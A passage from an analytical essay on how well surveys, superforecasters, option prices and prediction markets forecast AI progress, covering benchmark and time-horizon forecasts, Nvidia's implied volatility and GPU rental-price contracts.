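Of the 906 intervals, 702 (77%) contained the outcome, which is close to 80%. This is much weaker evidence than 906 independent forecasts would provide, because there were only seven outcomes, one per question. If revenue had ended the year at $18 billion, for example, the total would have been different. The OSWorld row is also uncertain, because Epoch AI raised that outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis, and the coverage figure may be based on the lower value.

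The respondents were not typical of AI experts. Most had worked in the field for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. A survey of sceptics might have found lower medians and worse coverage. However, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them sooner.

This optimistic group's median forecast was within a point of the outcome on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Many respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts described how hard the tasks were without extrapolating past scores, and many thought laboratories would avoid publishing strong cybersecurity results. Some of the overestimates came from people with a professional interest in fast progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in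 2026*, two members of that forecasting group did worst on RE-Bench and another did worst on SWE-bench Verified, each by forecasting too high a score.

The median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the starting value shown to respondents was too low. That value, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated value. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and removed roughly half of the error on a log scale. Respondents also underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold over the forecast year. Many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even with the right starting value.

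### Medians and trend lines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger and more formal. It includes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters, who earned that label through accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The Institute pays participants and awards prizes for accuracy.

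In a late 2025 survey, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, compared with about two in the median forecast for 2026. The Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

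A record score can exceed a year-end forecast in January, but nobody can say that it fell short until the year is over. Any interim tally of resolved forecasts will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final one.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A further improvement of 10% by the end of the year would be enough to reach the expert median.

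The survey began 255 days before the end of the year. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, as METR's first paper found for the 50% horizon over 2019–2025, it would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time. If it doubled every 131 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. Applying these rates to the 80% horizon is reasonable because METR describes the trends at the two success rates as very similar. The median expert's forecast matched the older, slower trend, whether or not experts reasoned that way.

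Only the medians can be scored for this question, because the Institute's summary gives no other percentiles. The median of 3.4 hours doesn't show whether forecasters considered 6 hours quite possible or had almost ruled it out. The summary does give quartiles for the year in which most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Among experts, the median is 2050 and the quartiles are 2039 and 2065, assuming it happens before 2100. Those forecasts will take decades to score. Even the time-horizon forecast may be hard to score, because METR can change its tasks before the outcome is known, and Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

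Cotra published a range for the 50% horizon and the trend line she started from. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours, she got a little less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours in February suggests that she adjusted in the right direction. But the adjustment was small compared with the change in her view weeks later, when she guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

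Results on two or three AI questions are little evidence of whether forecasters are more accurate than a trend line. Expert forecasts of energy costs, and surveys that cover the same variables as market prices, have longer records and allow a fairer comparison.

### Asking for the probability of a break

All these questions ask where a measure will be on some date, so a forecaster who thinks a trend might break can only express that by widening the range. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters directly about a large acceleration.

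The question was whether effective compute, the measure of progress, would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines larger computing budgets with better algorithms. If a later model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If the log of effective compute rose by an average of g per year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to rise by at least 6g in two years instead of 2g, so its average yearly increase would have to at least triple.

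The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Ordinary variability around the trend cannot explain probabilities that high. In the technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, the yearly standard deviation K was roughly 0.76 times the rate of improvement. If effective compute behaved similarly, and shocks carried over from year to year as they did in those data, a two-year total would have a standard deviation of about 1.3g, where g is the trend's yearly growth. An increase of 6g would be 3.1 standard deviations above the trend, with a chance of about 1 in 1,000 in any one period. Applying a rule for technology costs to effective compute is doubtful, and the increase could occur in any of several periods, but neither point explains why the forecasters' probabilities were so much higher. Almost all of their probability must come from the belief that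 the process itself could change.

The two groups' forecasts were closer when they assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters regarded such a result as an important warning sign, while the experts' median barely moved. The experts did think acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. If AI systems beat humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, neither group would have changed its forecasts much, because many forecasters already expected such scores by 2027.

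With only 18 participants, a few different answers could change these medians, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Participants also understood the question differently, as their written explanations show. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

The outcome will be only weak evidence about which group was better calibrated. If the acceleration happens, it will favour the experts' 20% over the superforecasters' 8% by a ratio of 2.5 to 1, while its absence would favour the superforecasters by 92 to 80, or 1.15 to 1. Judging the probabilities forecasters give to rare breaks takes dozens of separate questions, preferably about different measures.

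A smaller acceleration seems to have surprised some specialists. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, on a different measure from the pilot survey's. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

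### How people react to signs of a break

After a surprising result, a forecaster has to decide whether the trend has changed or the result was a fluke. Massey and Wu studied this decision experimentally in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Participants watched red and blue balls being drawn, at first from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance of a permanent switch to a mostly blue bin. After each draw, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, so their answers could be compared with the correct probability from Bayes' rule.

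How much one blue ball should matter depends heavily on those two facts. Here are two environments of the kind Massey and Wu used.

| | Rare switches, weak signals | Frequent switches, strong signals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2% | 20% |
| Share of red balls, first bin and second bin | 60% and 40% | 90% and 10% |
| Correct probability of a switch after one blue ball | 3% | 69% |
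| After two blue balls in a row | 7% | 97% |

In the first environment, the odds of a switch before the first draw are 0.02/0.98. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely (60/40) after a switch as without one, so drawing one raises the probability of a switch only to 3%. In the second environment, the odds start at 0.25, and one blue ball multiplies them by nine.

Participants adjusted too little for these differences. Someone who answers 30% after a single blue ball in both environments gives ten times the correct probability in the first and less than half of it in the second. Massey and Wu found that participants overreacted when switches were rare and signals weak, and underreacted when switches were frequent and signals strong. They called this system neglect, because people focused on the signals and neglected the system that produced them.

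Forecasts of FrontierMath scores look somewhat like the first environment. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the survey's median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual outcome to about 10% above it, and Epoch AI suggests that forecasters updated slightly too much. The announcement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, since Epoch's own best measurement of o3 was 18.7%. But the overshoot was smaller than the original error, so the people who reacted still improved their forecasts. Revenue looks more like the second environment, because the figures are fairly reliable and growth was changing fast. People who kept forecasting that revenue would grow two to three times a year reacted too little.

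These parallels are loose because the people in the experiments knew how often switches occurred and how informative each ball was, and nobody knows either number for AI progress. A strong reaction to a new model can therefore be an error or a reasonable bet that breaks are common.

### Do forecasts move too much?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test of over- and underreaction that doesn't require knowing the correct probability at each moment. The test compares how far a forecast moves with how much uncertainty those moves remove.

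Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to an event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

This is because a rational forecaster cannot expect to revise her probability p in a particular direction. If she expects p to be 60% tomorrow, it should already be 60% today. Her daily change in p therefore averages zero, so the expected value of tomorrow's p² is today's p² plus the expected squared change. Since uncertainty is p − p², it falls on average by the expected squared change. Adding up the days gives the result for the whole period.

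Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance. News next month has a 10% chance of raising that to 50%, and otherwise will rule the event out.

| | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p goes from 5% to 50% | 10% | 0.2025 | −0.2025 | +0.405 |
| p goes from 5% to 0% | 90% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | −0.045 |

The average difference is 0.1 × 0.405 − 0.9 × 0.045 = 0. Anyone who saw only the first case would find far too much movement, though the forecaster made no mistake. The test therefore needs many questions, and they should not all depend on the same news.

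The same logic limits how often a single forecast should change sharply. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, so if she gives an event a 1% chance, she should later reach 50% at most one time in fifty. If the part of Cotra's January range above her median is treated as a bell curve on a log scale, it gives horizons over 100 hours a probability of about 1%. Weeks later, her central guess was over 100 hours. The most likely explanation is that her January range was too narrow at the top. Her January forecast was also about METR's measurements, while her later guess was about the true horizon, and a 1% tail can't be estimated reliably from a range defined by two percentiles.

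This test can't be applied to Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system, even though that date is well over a decade earlier now than it was in 2020. The test needs the probability of an event, and a median date can move without any error by the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year. The median is then always about 13.5 years away, so the date moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI, although the forecaster's view of the yearly chance never changes.

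This can be solved by taking the full forecast distribution on each day and tracking the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year, such as 2035. The test can then be run on that series before the question resolves, using the uncertainty that remains on the last day. A large excess of movement would still be hard to interpret, because this is only one series and its history could resemble the first row of the table. Probabilities for 2030 and 2040 would add little, because the same news moves all three.

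The forecast also pools many people's views, so it moves when users with different views join, even if nobody has learned anything. Small fluctuations add up too. If a probability moves by two points every day for a year, its total movement is 365 × 0.02² = 0.146, even if it ends the year where it began. That is more than half of the largest possible fall in uncertainty. Checking the series once a month would remove most of this noise and keep the response to real news.

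A steady drift towards earlier dates suggests the opposite error, underreaction, but the test can miss it. If a forecast climbs from 5% to 100% in nineteen steps of five points, its movement is 19 × 0.05² = 0.0475, which equals the uncertainty it removes, so the forecast passes the test. A simpler check is whether past revisions predict the next one, which they should not. If Metaculus's revisions on many separate AI questions tended to continue in the same direction, its users could have improved their forecasts by moving further the first time.

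## Variability implied by option prices

Unlike most survey respondents, option traders lose money when their ranges are too narrow. An option's price depends on how far traders think the share price will move, so analysts can estimate variability from it. Options on shares in Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, trade every day and provide a useful test.

### How an option price reveals volatility

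A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) by a certain date. A put gives the right to sell at the strike. If a share trades at $110 when a call with a strike of $100 expires, the owner can buy at $100 and sell at $110, so the call is worth $10. If the share trades at $90, the call is worthless and a put with the same strike is worth $10.

Options are worth more when larger price moves are expected, because an option's owner gains from a large move in one direction and can never lose more than the price of the option. Suppose a $100 share will be worth either $104 or $96 tomorrow, and ignore interest. A call with a strike of $100 will pay $4 or nothing. A trader can get the same payoff by borrowing $48 and buying half a share. Tomorrow the half share will be worth $52 or $48, which leaves $4 or nothing after the trader repays the loan. This position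 costs $2 today, so the call must also cost $2, or traders could make a riskless profit. If the share could move by $8 instead of $4, the call would cost $4 by the same argument.

This calculation doesn't use the probability of a rise. The option's price depends on the size of the possible moves, so anyone who knows the price can work out the size.

Real pricing models chain many such steps together. With infinitely many tiny steps, the price of a call becomes the Black–Scholes formula:

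price = S × N(d₁) − X × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/X) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, X the strike, r the interest rate, T the time to expiry in years and σ the yearly volatility. N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Every input except σ is observable, and the implied volatility is the σ for which the formula gives the market price.

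Analysts find the volatility implied by an option's price by trial and error, adjusting their estimate until a pricing model roughly reproduces the market price. Entropic Thoughts' *Nvidia Stock Crash Prediction*, a blog post from January 2026, works through a call option with a strike price of $170 and 31 days to expiry. Nvidia's shares traded at $184.94 and the call at $18.68. A model built from one-day steps prices the call at $24.74 if daily moves are 4%, which is too high, and at $18.53 if they are 2.2%, which is close enough to the market price.

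If daily moves are independent, yearly volatility is daily volatility times the square root of the number of days. The chain has a step for every calendar day, so the yearly figure is 2.2% × √365, or 42%. Entropic Thoughts mistakenly multiplies by √252, for the roughly 252 trading days in a year, and gets 35%. The mistake is easy to make because both conventions are common. Dividing 42% by √252 gives a volatility of 2.65% per trading day.

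### From option prices to a whole distribution

A trader who buys a call and a put, both with a strike equal to the current share price, is paid the size of the share's move in either direction. If each option costs $2.70 on a $100 share, the trader breaks even when the share moves by 5.4%, which analysts call the implied move. It corresponds to an average absolute move. For a bell curve, that average is about 0.8 standard deviations, so an implied move of 5.4% means a standard deviation of about 6.8%.

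Options with other strikes fill in the rest of the distribution. These prices are invented, for a share that trades at $100.

| Strike | Price of call | Difference from next call | Implied chance of ending higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $21.00 | $8.00 | 80% above $85 |
| $90 | $13.00 | $6.00 | 60% above $95 |
| $100 | $7.00 | $3.80 | 38% above $105 |
| $110 | $3.20 | $2.00 | 20% above $115 |
| $120 | $1.20 | | |

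Someone who buys the $90 call and sells the $100 call pays $6. The position returns $10 if the share ends above $100, nothing if it ends below $90, and something in between otherwise. Paying $6 for a possible $10 suggests a chance of roughly 60% that the share ends above $95. Subtracting the chance that it ends above $105 leaves a 22% chance that it ends between $95 and $105.

Option prices give some evidence about the tails, unlike surveys that ask for three percentiles, although options with extreme strikes trade thinly. Entropic Thoughts found that the implied daily volatility of Nvidia calls with 340 days to run rose from 3.0% at a strike of $120 to 3.5% at $80. If traders expected the log of the future price to follow a single bell curve, every strike would give the same volatility. The higher values at low strikes mean that option prices put more weight on a crash than a bell curve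 would.

### Payment for bearing risk

The distribution must be adjusted before it can serve as a forecast, because investors pay extra for protection against losses. Suppose a $100 share will be worth $120 or $80 in a year, the interest rate is zero, and the real chance of a rise is 60%. The share will be worth $104 on average, and investors demand that $4 gain for holding it. By the same hedging argument as before, a put with a strike of $100 costs $10. The put pays $20 if the share falls, which has a 40% chance, so it pays $8 on average. Taking the put's price as a forecast would imply a 50% chance of a fall instead of the real 40%.

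Traders call the 50% a risk-neutral probability because it would be correct if nobody demanded payment for risk. The width of the distribution usually includes a risk premium too. Volatility tends to jump when share prices crash, so option sellers lose most when their other investments are also losing. They charge for this, which is why implied volatility usually exceeds the volatility that follows. Tests that compare implied with historical volatility have to allow for this difference.

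### Nvidia's results days

Company results are a convenient test because traders know the date in advance. Matthews reports in *Nvidia shares set for $280 billion price swing after earnings, options show* that options implied a 5.4% move after Nvidia's results of 26 August 2026, down from 6.5% before the May results. *Nvidia Options Price a $280 Billion Earnings Swing* (2026), by the options data firm ORATS, compares this with an average actual move of 7.4% over the previous 12 quarters. ORATS's founder told Reuters that the low figure showed some complacency.

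The 5.4% move implied by option prices was well above the average for recent reports but well below the three-year average. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*, calculated an average next-day move of 4.0% for the eight reports up to and including August 2026. Without August, the average for the previous seven is 3.3%.

The two averages are also hard to reconcile. Both include those seven reports, so ORATS's figure can be right only if the five earlier ones averaged about 13%. Chris Murphy of the trading firm Susquehanna does describe moves of 10, 15 and 20% early in the AI boom, but the averages may instead differ because ORATS and Phillips measure moves differently.

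The actual move in August was a rise of 8.7%, well above what options had implied. But in November, options implied a move of up to 8.5%, according to CNA's *Nvidia shares set for $335 billion swing after earnings, options show*, and the shares fell by 2.9% the next day. The table also includes the February 2025 results, using the move implied three weeks earlier.

| Results published | Implied move | Actual move | Actual move in implied standard deviations |
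|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025 | 9.8% | −8.5% | 0.7 |
| 26 August 2026 | 5.4% | +8.7% | 1.3 |
| 17 November 2026 | 8.5% | −2.9% | 0.3 |

None of these moves is a big surprise. Under a bell curve, there is about a 20% chance of a move at least as large as August's and about a 21% chance of one no larger than November's.

Murphy told Reuters in August that over the past two years actual moves had frequently fallen short of implied ones. Most moves should fall short even if options are fairly priced, because the implied move is an average, which a few large moves pull up. If moves follow a bell curve, 58% are smaller than the average. Nvidia's record is more lopsided, since two of Phillips's eight reports account for more than half of the total movement. Someone who bought a call and a put before every report could lose money most of the time and still break even overall.

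The November figures also show how much the implied move depends on the period an option covers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned five days before the results, and Murphy said the 8.5% reflected the risk of other news over three days as well as the results. Matthews's *Nvidia options traders bank on longer-term stock recovery* gives a 90-day implied volatility of about 52% after the resignation, or 3.3% per trading day. If the 8.5% covered three trading days and two of them had this ordinary volatility, the implied move for the results alone was about 7.7%, which is within Phillips's range of 7 to 8.5%.

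The shares lost about 19% over the results day and the two days after it, more than twice the implied move. They fell 3.3% on Thursday, to $145.98, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 19* (2026), and about 14% on Friday. Judged on the results day alone, the options were overpriced.

### The fall after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's shares barely reacted for several days, then fell 17% on 27 January. The fall erased about $590 billion of market value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shares no longer bulletproof as DeepSeek fears linger* (2025).

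OptionStrat, which sells options software, reports in its blog post *DeepSeek and Reality (And Not the Artificial Kind)* that Nvidia's implied volatility was 42% a year just before the fall. That is 2.65% per trading day, so the 17% fall was 6.4 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a fall at least that large has a chance of about one in 13 billion on any one day, or about once in 50 million years of trading.

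This result depends more on the assumption of a bell curve than on the 42%. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, such a fall should happen about once every five years, so the choice of curve changes the estimated frequency by a factor of ten million.

The 6.4 is also uncertain because OptionStrat doesn't give the maturity of the options. Before the fall, options implied a 7.8% move after the February results, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.8%. If the 42% came from options that covered 30 trading days, including the day of that move, the results would account for almost half of the total variance. Ordinary days would then have a standard deviation of only 2.0%, and the fall would be 8.5 standard deviations.

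OptionStrat reports that implied volatility rose to 67% on the day of the fall, or 4.2% per trading day. The exponentially weighted estimate described earlier would have jumped too. With a starting value of 2.65% and the usual weight of 0.94 on the old variance, a 17% fall raises it to √(0.94 × 2.65² + 0.06 × 17²), or 4.9%. The options market reacted a little less, which makes sense because an option's price reflects average volatility until it expires, and traders could expect volatility to fall somewhat before then.

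They didn't expect all of it to return before the February results. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia investors seek cover after years of YOLO rally chasing* (2025) reports that the implied move for the day of those results rose from 7.8% to 9.8% and investors were buying puts heavily. The repricing stayed mostly within AI-related shares. *Why vol markets shrugged off Nvidia rout* reports little effect on wider volatility markets, partly because shares moved in different directions.

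### Two estimates of a crash

Entropic Thoughts extracted implied volatility from option prices to help forecast, for a contest, whether Nvidia's shares would close below $100 on any day in 2026. The shares were at $184, so this required a fall of 46%. A random walk with constant volatility, based on returns in 2025, gave this a probability near zero and a fall to $130 a probability of 23%. If the walk had no drift, the 23% implies that "near zero" means about 4%.

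Entropic Thoughts argues that the weak point is the assumption that volatility is constant. A fall to $130 would suggest that the market had become more volatile, which would make a further fall to $100 less surprising. The price of options with a strike of $100 can reflect this possibility. These options implied a volatility of 3.1% a day, and simulating prices with that volatility gave a 24% chance of reaching $100.

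That probability looks too low for its inputs. Over 340 days, daily moves of 3.1% give a standard deviation of 57% in logs, and $100 is 61% below the starting price in logs, or 1.08 standard deviations. A random walk without drift has a 14% chance of ending at least that low. About half the paths that reach $100 end above it, so the chance of reaching it at some point is about 28%. The simulated prices also drift slightly downwards in logs, which raises the chance to about 34%. With 235 steps, the number of trading days in the period, the chance is 24%, so calendar days and trading days may have been confused again.

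Both figures are risk-neutral probabilities. Entropic Thoughts converted the 24% to a real-world probability of 14%, using a curve that Vincent-Humphreys and Noss fitted for such conversions at the Bank of England in 2012. The same curve would lower 34% to about 25%. The correction is rough because the curve was fitted to a share index instead of Nvidia and applies to the price on a final date, not to the lowest price along the way. Entropic Thoughts suspected that a curve fitted to Nvidia would lower the probability further and settled on 10%.

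The shares later came fairly close. They reached a record close of $239.24 on 6 October 2026, then fell to about $126 on 20 November, a loss of 47% in 45 days. Even with daily volatility of 3.1%, this is a fall of about three standard deviations, although choosing the peak and the trough in hindsight exaggerates it. One year isn't enough to tell whether 10% or 25% was the better forecast. But the fall does support Entropic Thoughts' objection to constant volatility, and a forecaster who had relied on the random walk would have been far too confident that the shares wouldn't crash.

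### What Nvidia's share price measures

A forecaster of AI progress would want to know what causes the share-price variability that option prices imply. A share price depends on expected profits and on the interest rate at which investors discount them. Faster AI progress may raise demand for chips or let laboratories do the same work with fewer.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, attributes the market's fall after R1's release largely to the model's low cost. R1 performed almost as well as the best models available, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips. Demand for AI chips did not decline in the following eighteen months.

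In July 2026 another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the frontier. This time Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6%, while those of two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Kimi K3 cost about as much as other frontier models, so its release gave investors little new information about demand for chips. Taboga warns that other events overlapped with both releases, including company results and, in 2026, renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of either model. Still, if investors had been reacting to capability alone, Nvidia's share price should have reacted in roughly the same way to both near-frontier models.

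Nvidia's sales are a more direct measure of spending on AI, but its shares can fall even after strong sales. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier and about $7 billion more than analysts had expected. Its forecast for the next quarter also beat expectations. The shares rose at first, then ended the next day lower. NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights* attributes the shares' recent losses to Huang's departure and fears of slower AI spending, while Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) describes growing expectations of a rise in interest rates.

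*Nvidia option trader scores 1,984% gain after CEO Huang’s return*, in The Straits Times, reports that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November and its shares rose 31% in a day, to $165.05. This rise followed a leadership decision and was larger in percentage terms than the fall after DeepSeek.

Implied volatility has the same problem. Nvidia's rose from 42% to 67% after DeepSeek (a 60% increase) and from about 33% to 52% in the month up to Huang's resignation (a 58% increase). The maturities of the options may differ, but nobody could tell from size alone which increase came from news about AI. A forecaster can use these prices to set a range for Nvidia's shares. To turn that into a range for a capability index, the forecaster would need to know how much of the volatility comes from AI progress, and whether faster progress would push the shares up or down.

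## Prediction markets and compute futures, tested on GPU rental prices

Contracts on GPU rental prices are tied more directly to AI progress than Nvidia's shares are, because they pay out according to the price of AI computing. That price still depends on the supply of chips and electricity as well as demand for AI, but not directly on who runs Nvidia. Rental prices also fell for a long time and then rose sharply in 2025 and 2026, which makes them a test of whether forecasts from analysts, traders or past data allowed for a reversal.

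### From a set of contracts to a distribution

Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. On 6 August 2026, a trader could pay 30 cents for a contract that would pay out if the H200, an Nvidia AI chip, rented for more than $5 an hour on average in August (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). At that price, a buyer breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance of happening, so the implied probability is 30%, before any adjustment for risk.

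One contract gives a single point on the distribution of a chip's rental price on a given date, and several contracts with different thresholds (strikes) give most of the rest. As an invented example, suppose contracts on the H100, an older chip, have strikes of $2.00, $2.50, $3.00 and $3.50 and cost 90, 60, 20 and 5 cents.

| Price range | Chance of exceeding the lower end | Chance of exceeding the upper end | Probability of the range | Midpoint |
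|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50–2.00 | 100% | 90% | 10% | $1.75 |
| $2.00–2.50 | 90% | 60% | 30% | $2.25 |
| $2.50–3.00 | 60% | 20% | 40% | $2.75 |
| $3.00–3.50 | 20% | 5% | 15% | $3.25 |
| $3.50–4.00 | 5% | 0% | 5% | $3.75 |

The mean of the midpoints, weighted by their probabilities, is $2.63. The variance is 0.247, so the standard deviation is $0.50. Spreading the probability evenly over each range, instead of putting it all at the midpoint, raises the standard deviation to $0.52.

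The limits of $1.50 and $4.00 are assumptions, since no contract covers prices beyond the outermost strikes. If the upper limit were $6.00, the mean would rise by only five cents, but the standard deviation would rise from $0.50 to $0.64. The contracts therefore give a fairly reliable estimate of the expected price but a much less reliable one of its variability.

Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, offers contracts on the range in which the rental price of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, will end the year. Armani (2026) reports in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* that the B200 rented for $6.17 an hour on 17 August. Traders gave the price a 65% chance of ending 2026 below $6.00 and a 5% chance of ending below $3.50.

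If the log of the price follows a bell curve, two such probabilities determine the curve. On a standard bell curve, 65% of outcomes lie below 0.385 and 5% lie below −1.645, which is 2.03 standard deviations lower. The logs of $6.00 and $3.50 differ by 0.539, so the standard deviation is 0.539/2.03, or about 0.27. The median is $5.42, and the 95% interval runs from $3.22 to $9.11. The upper half of that interval depends entirely on the assumed shape, because both thresholds were below the price at the time.

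August 17 was about four and a half months before the end of the year, so a standard deviation of 0.27 corresponds to about 0.43 over a full year. That is close to the 42% yearly volatility that options implied for Nvidia's shares just before the DeepSeek fall.

The range of outcomes a contract implies also depends on whether it pays out on an average price or on the price on one day. If a price follows a random walk, its average over the coming month has a standard deviation only 58% (1/√3) as large as that of the price on the last day, because prices early in the month have had little time to move. A forecaster who used the range for the monthly average as the range for the last day would make it far too narrow.

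### Why a futures price gives no range

A futures contract lets two traders agree today on a price for a later date. If the contract settles in cash, one trader pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the actual one. CME Group, which runs several US futures exchanges, plans to offer such contracts on H100 and B200 rentals. According to its *Compute Futures*, each contract will cover 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip. Someone who buys at $2.50 an hour receives 730 × $0.50 = $365 if the price settles at $3.00, and pays $365 if it settles at $2.00.

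Because gains and losses are symmetric, the fair futures price depends only on the expected level. Suppose traders think the H100 will rent for either $2.40 or $2.60, with equal probability. Ignoring any risk premium, the futures price is $2.50. It is still $2.50 if they think the H100 will rent for either $1.50 or $3.50. An event contract that pays $1 if the price exceeds $3.00 would be worth nothing in the first case and 50 cents in the second.

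A forward curve shows one implied price for each future date, so it has the same limitation. A flat curve could mean that traders expect a stable market, or that they think a large rise and a large fall are about equally likely. Analysts can measure how much futures prices have moved in the past, but they would need options on the futures to infer how much movement the market expects.

Forward curves for compute may still be more informative about the expected price level than those for oil or copper. If the futures price of copper is far above today's price, traders can buy copper now, store it and sell it later for a profit, which keeps the two prices close. Nobody can store computing time, so a compute futures price could be far above today's if traders expected a shortage.

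Kalshi began publishing forward curves for the B200, the H200 and the older A100 on 15 July 2026. It builds them from trading in its own weekly and monthly contracts, according to its announcement in Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026). Nobody can trade the curves, but companies can use them as reference prices in private deals. Roberts reports that the first curves showed fairly constant prices up to a year ahead. Each point on a curve reduces a distribution to one number, so a forecaster who wants a range needs the underlying contracts.

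### What trades and what is still waiting

| Instrument | Price it uses | State | Can give a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi event contracts | Ornn index | Traded by March 2026 | Yes, if enough strikes trade |
| Polymarket year-end ranges | Ornn index | Opened in July 2026 | Yes |
| Kalshi forward curves | Kalshi's own contracts | Published since July 2026, not tradeable | No |
| CME futures on the H100 and B200 | Silicon Data indices | Awaiting approval in November 2026 | No |
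| ICE futures | Ornn index | Awaiting approval in November 2026 | No |

Ornn and Silicon Data are startups that compile rental prices. ICE, short for Intercontinental Exchange, owns the New York Stock Exchange.

In August, CME Group (2026) announced that its compute futures would start trading on 5 October if regulators agreed. Later that month, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, asked for public comment on compute contracts. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*).

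In September, the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because of "novel or complex" issues, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. On 4 November, CME agreed to a further 60-day extension, on condition that no other regulated exchange list similar contracts in the meantime. Trading is therefore unlikely to start before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026).

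The CFTC's main worry is the price that would be used to settle the contracts. Most companies rent GPUs under private agreements, and a few large suppliers dominate the market. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the AI startup Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that someone could cheaply manipulate an index of short-term rentals because it would be based on so few transactions. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, pointed out that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. If that happened, even a busy futures market would give forecasters a poor measure of what computing costs.

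CME's product page lists compute futures but no options. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the startup Liquid Compute has applied to open a US exchange for both. For now, the closest thing to an option on compute is an event contract, which works like an option with a fixed payout.

### What thin trading does to the estimate

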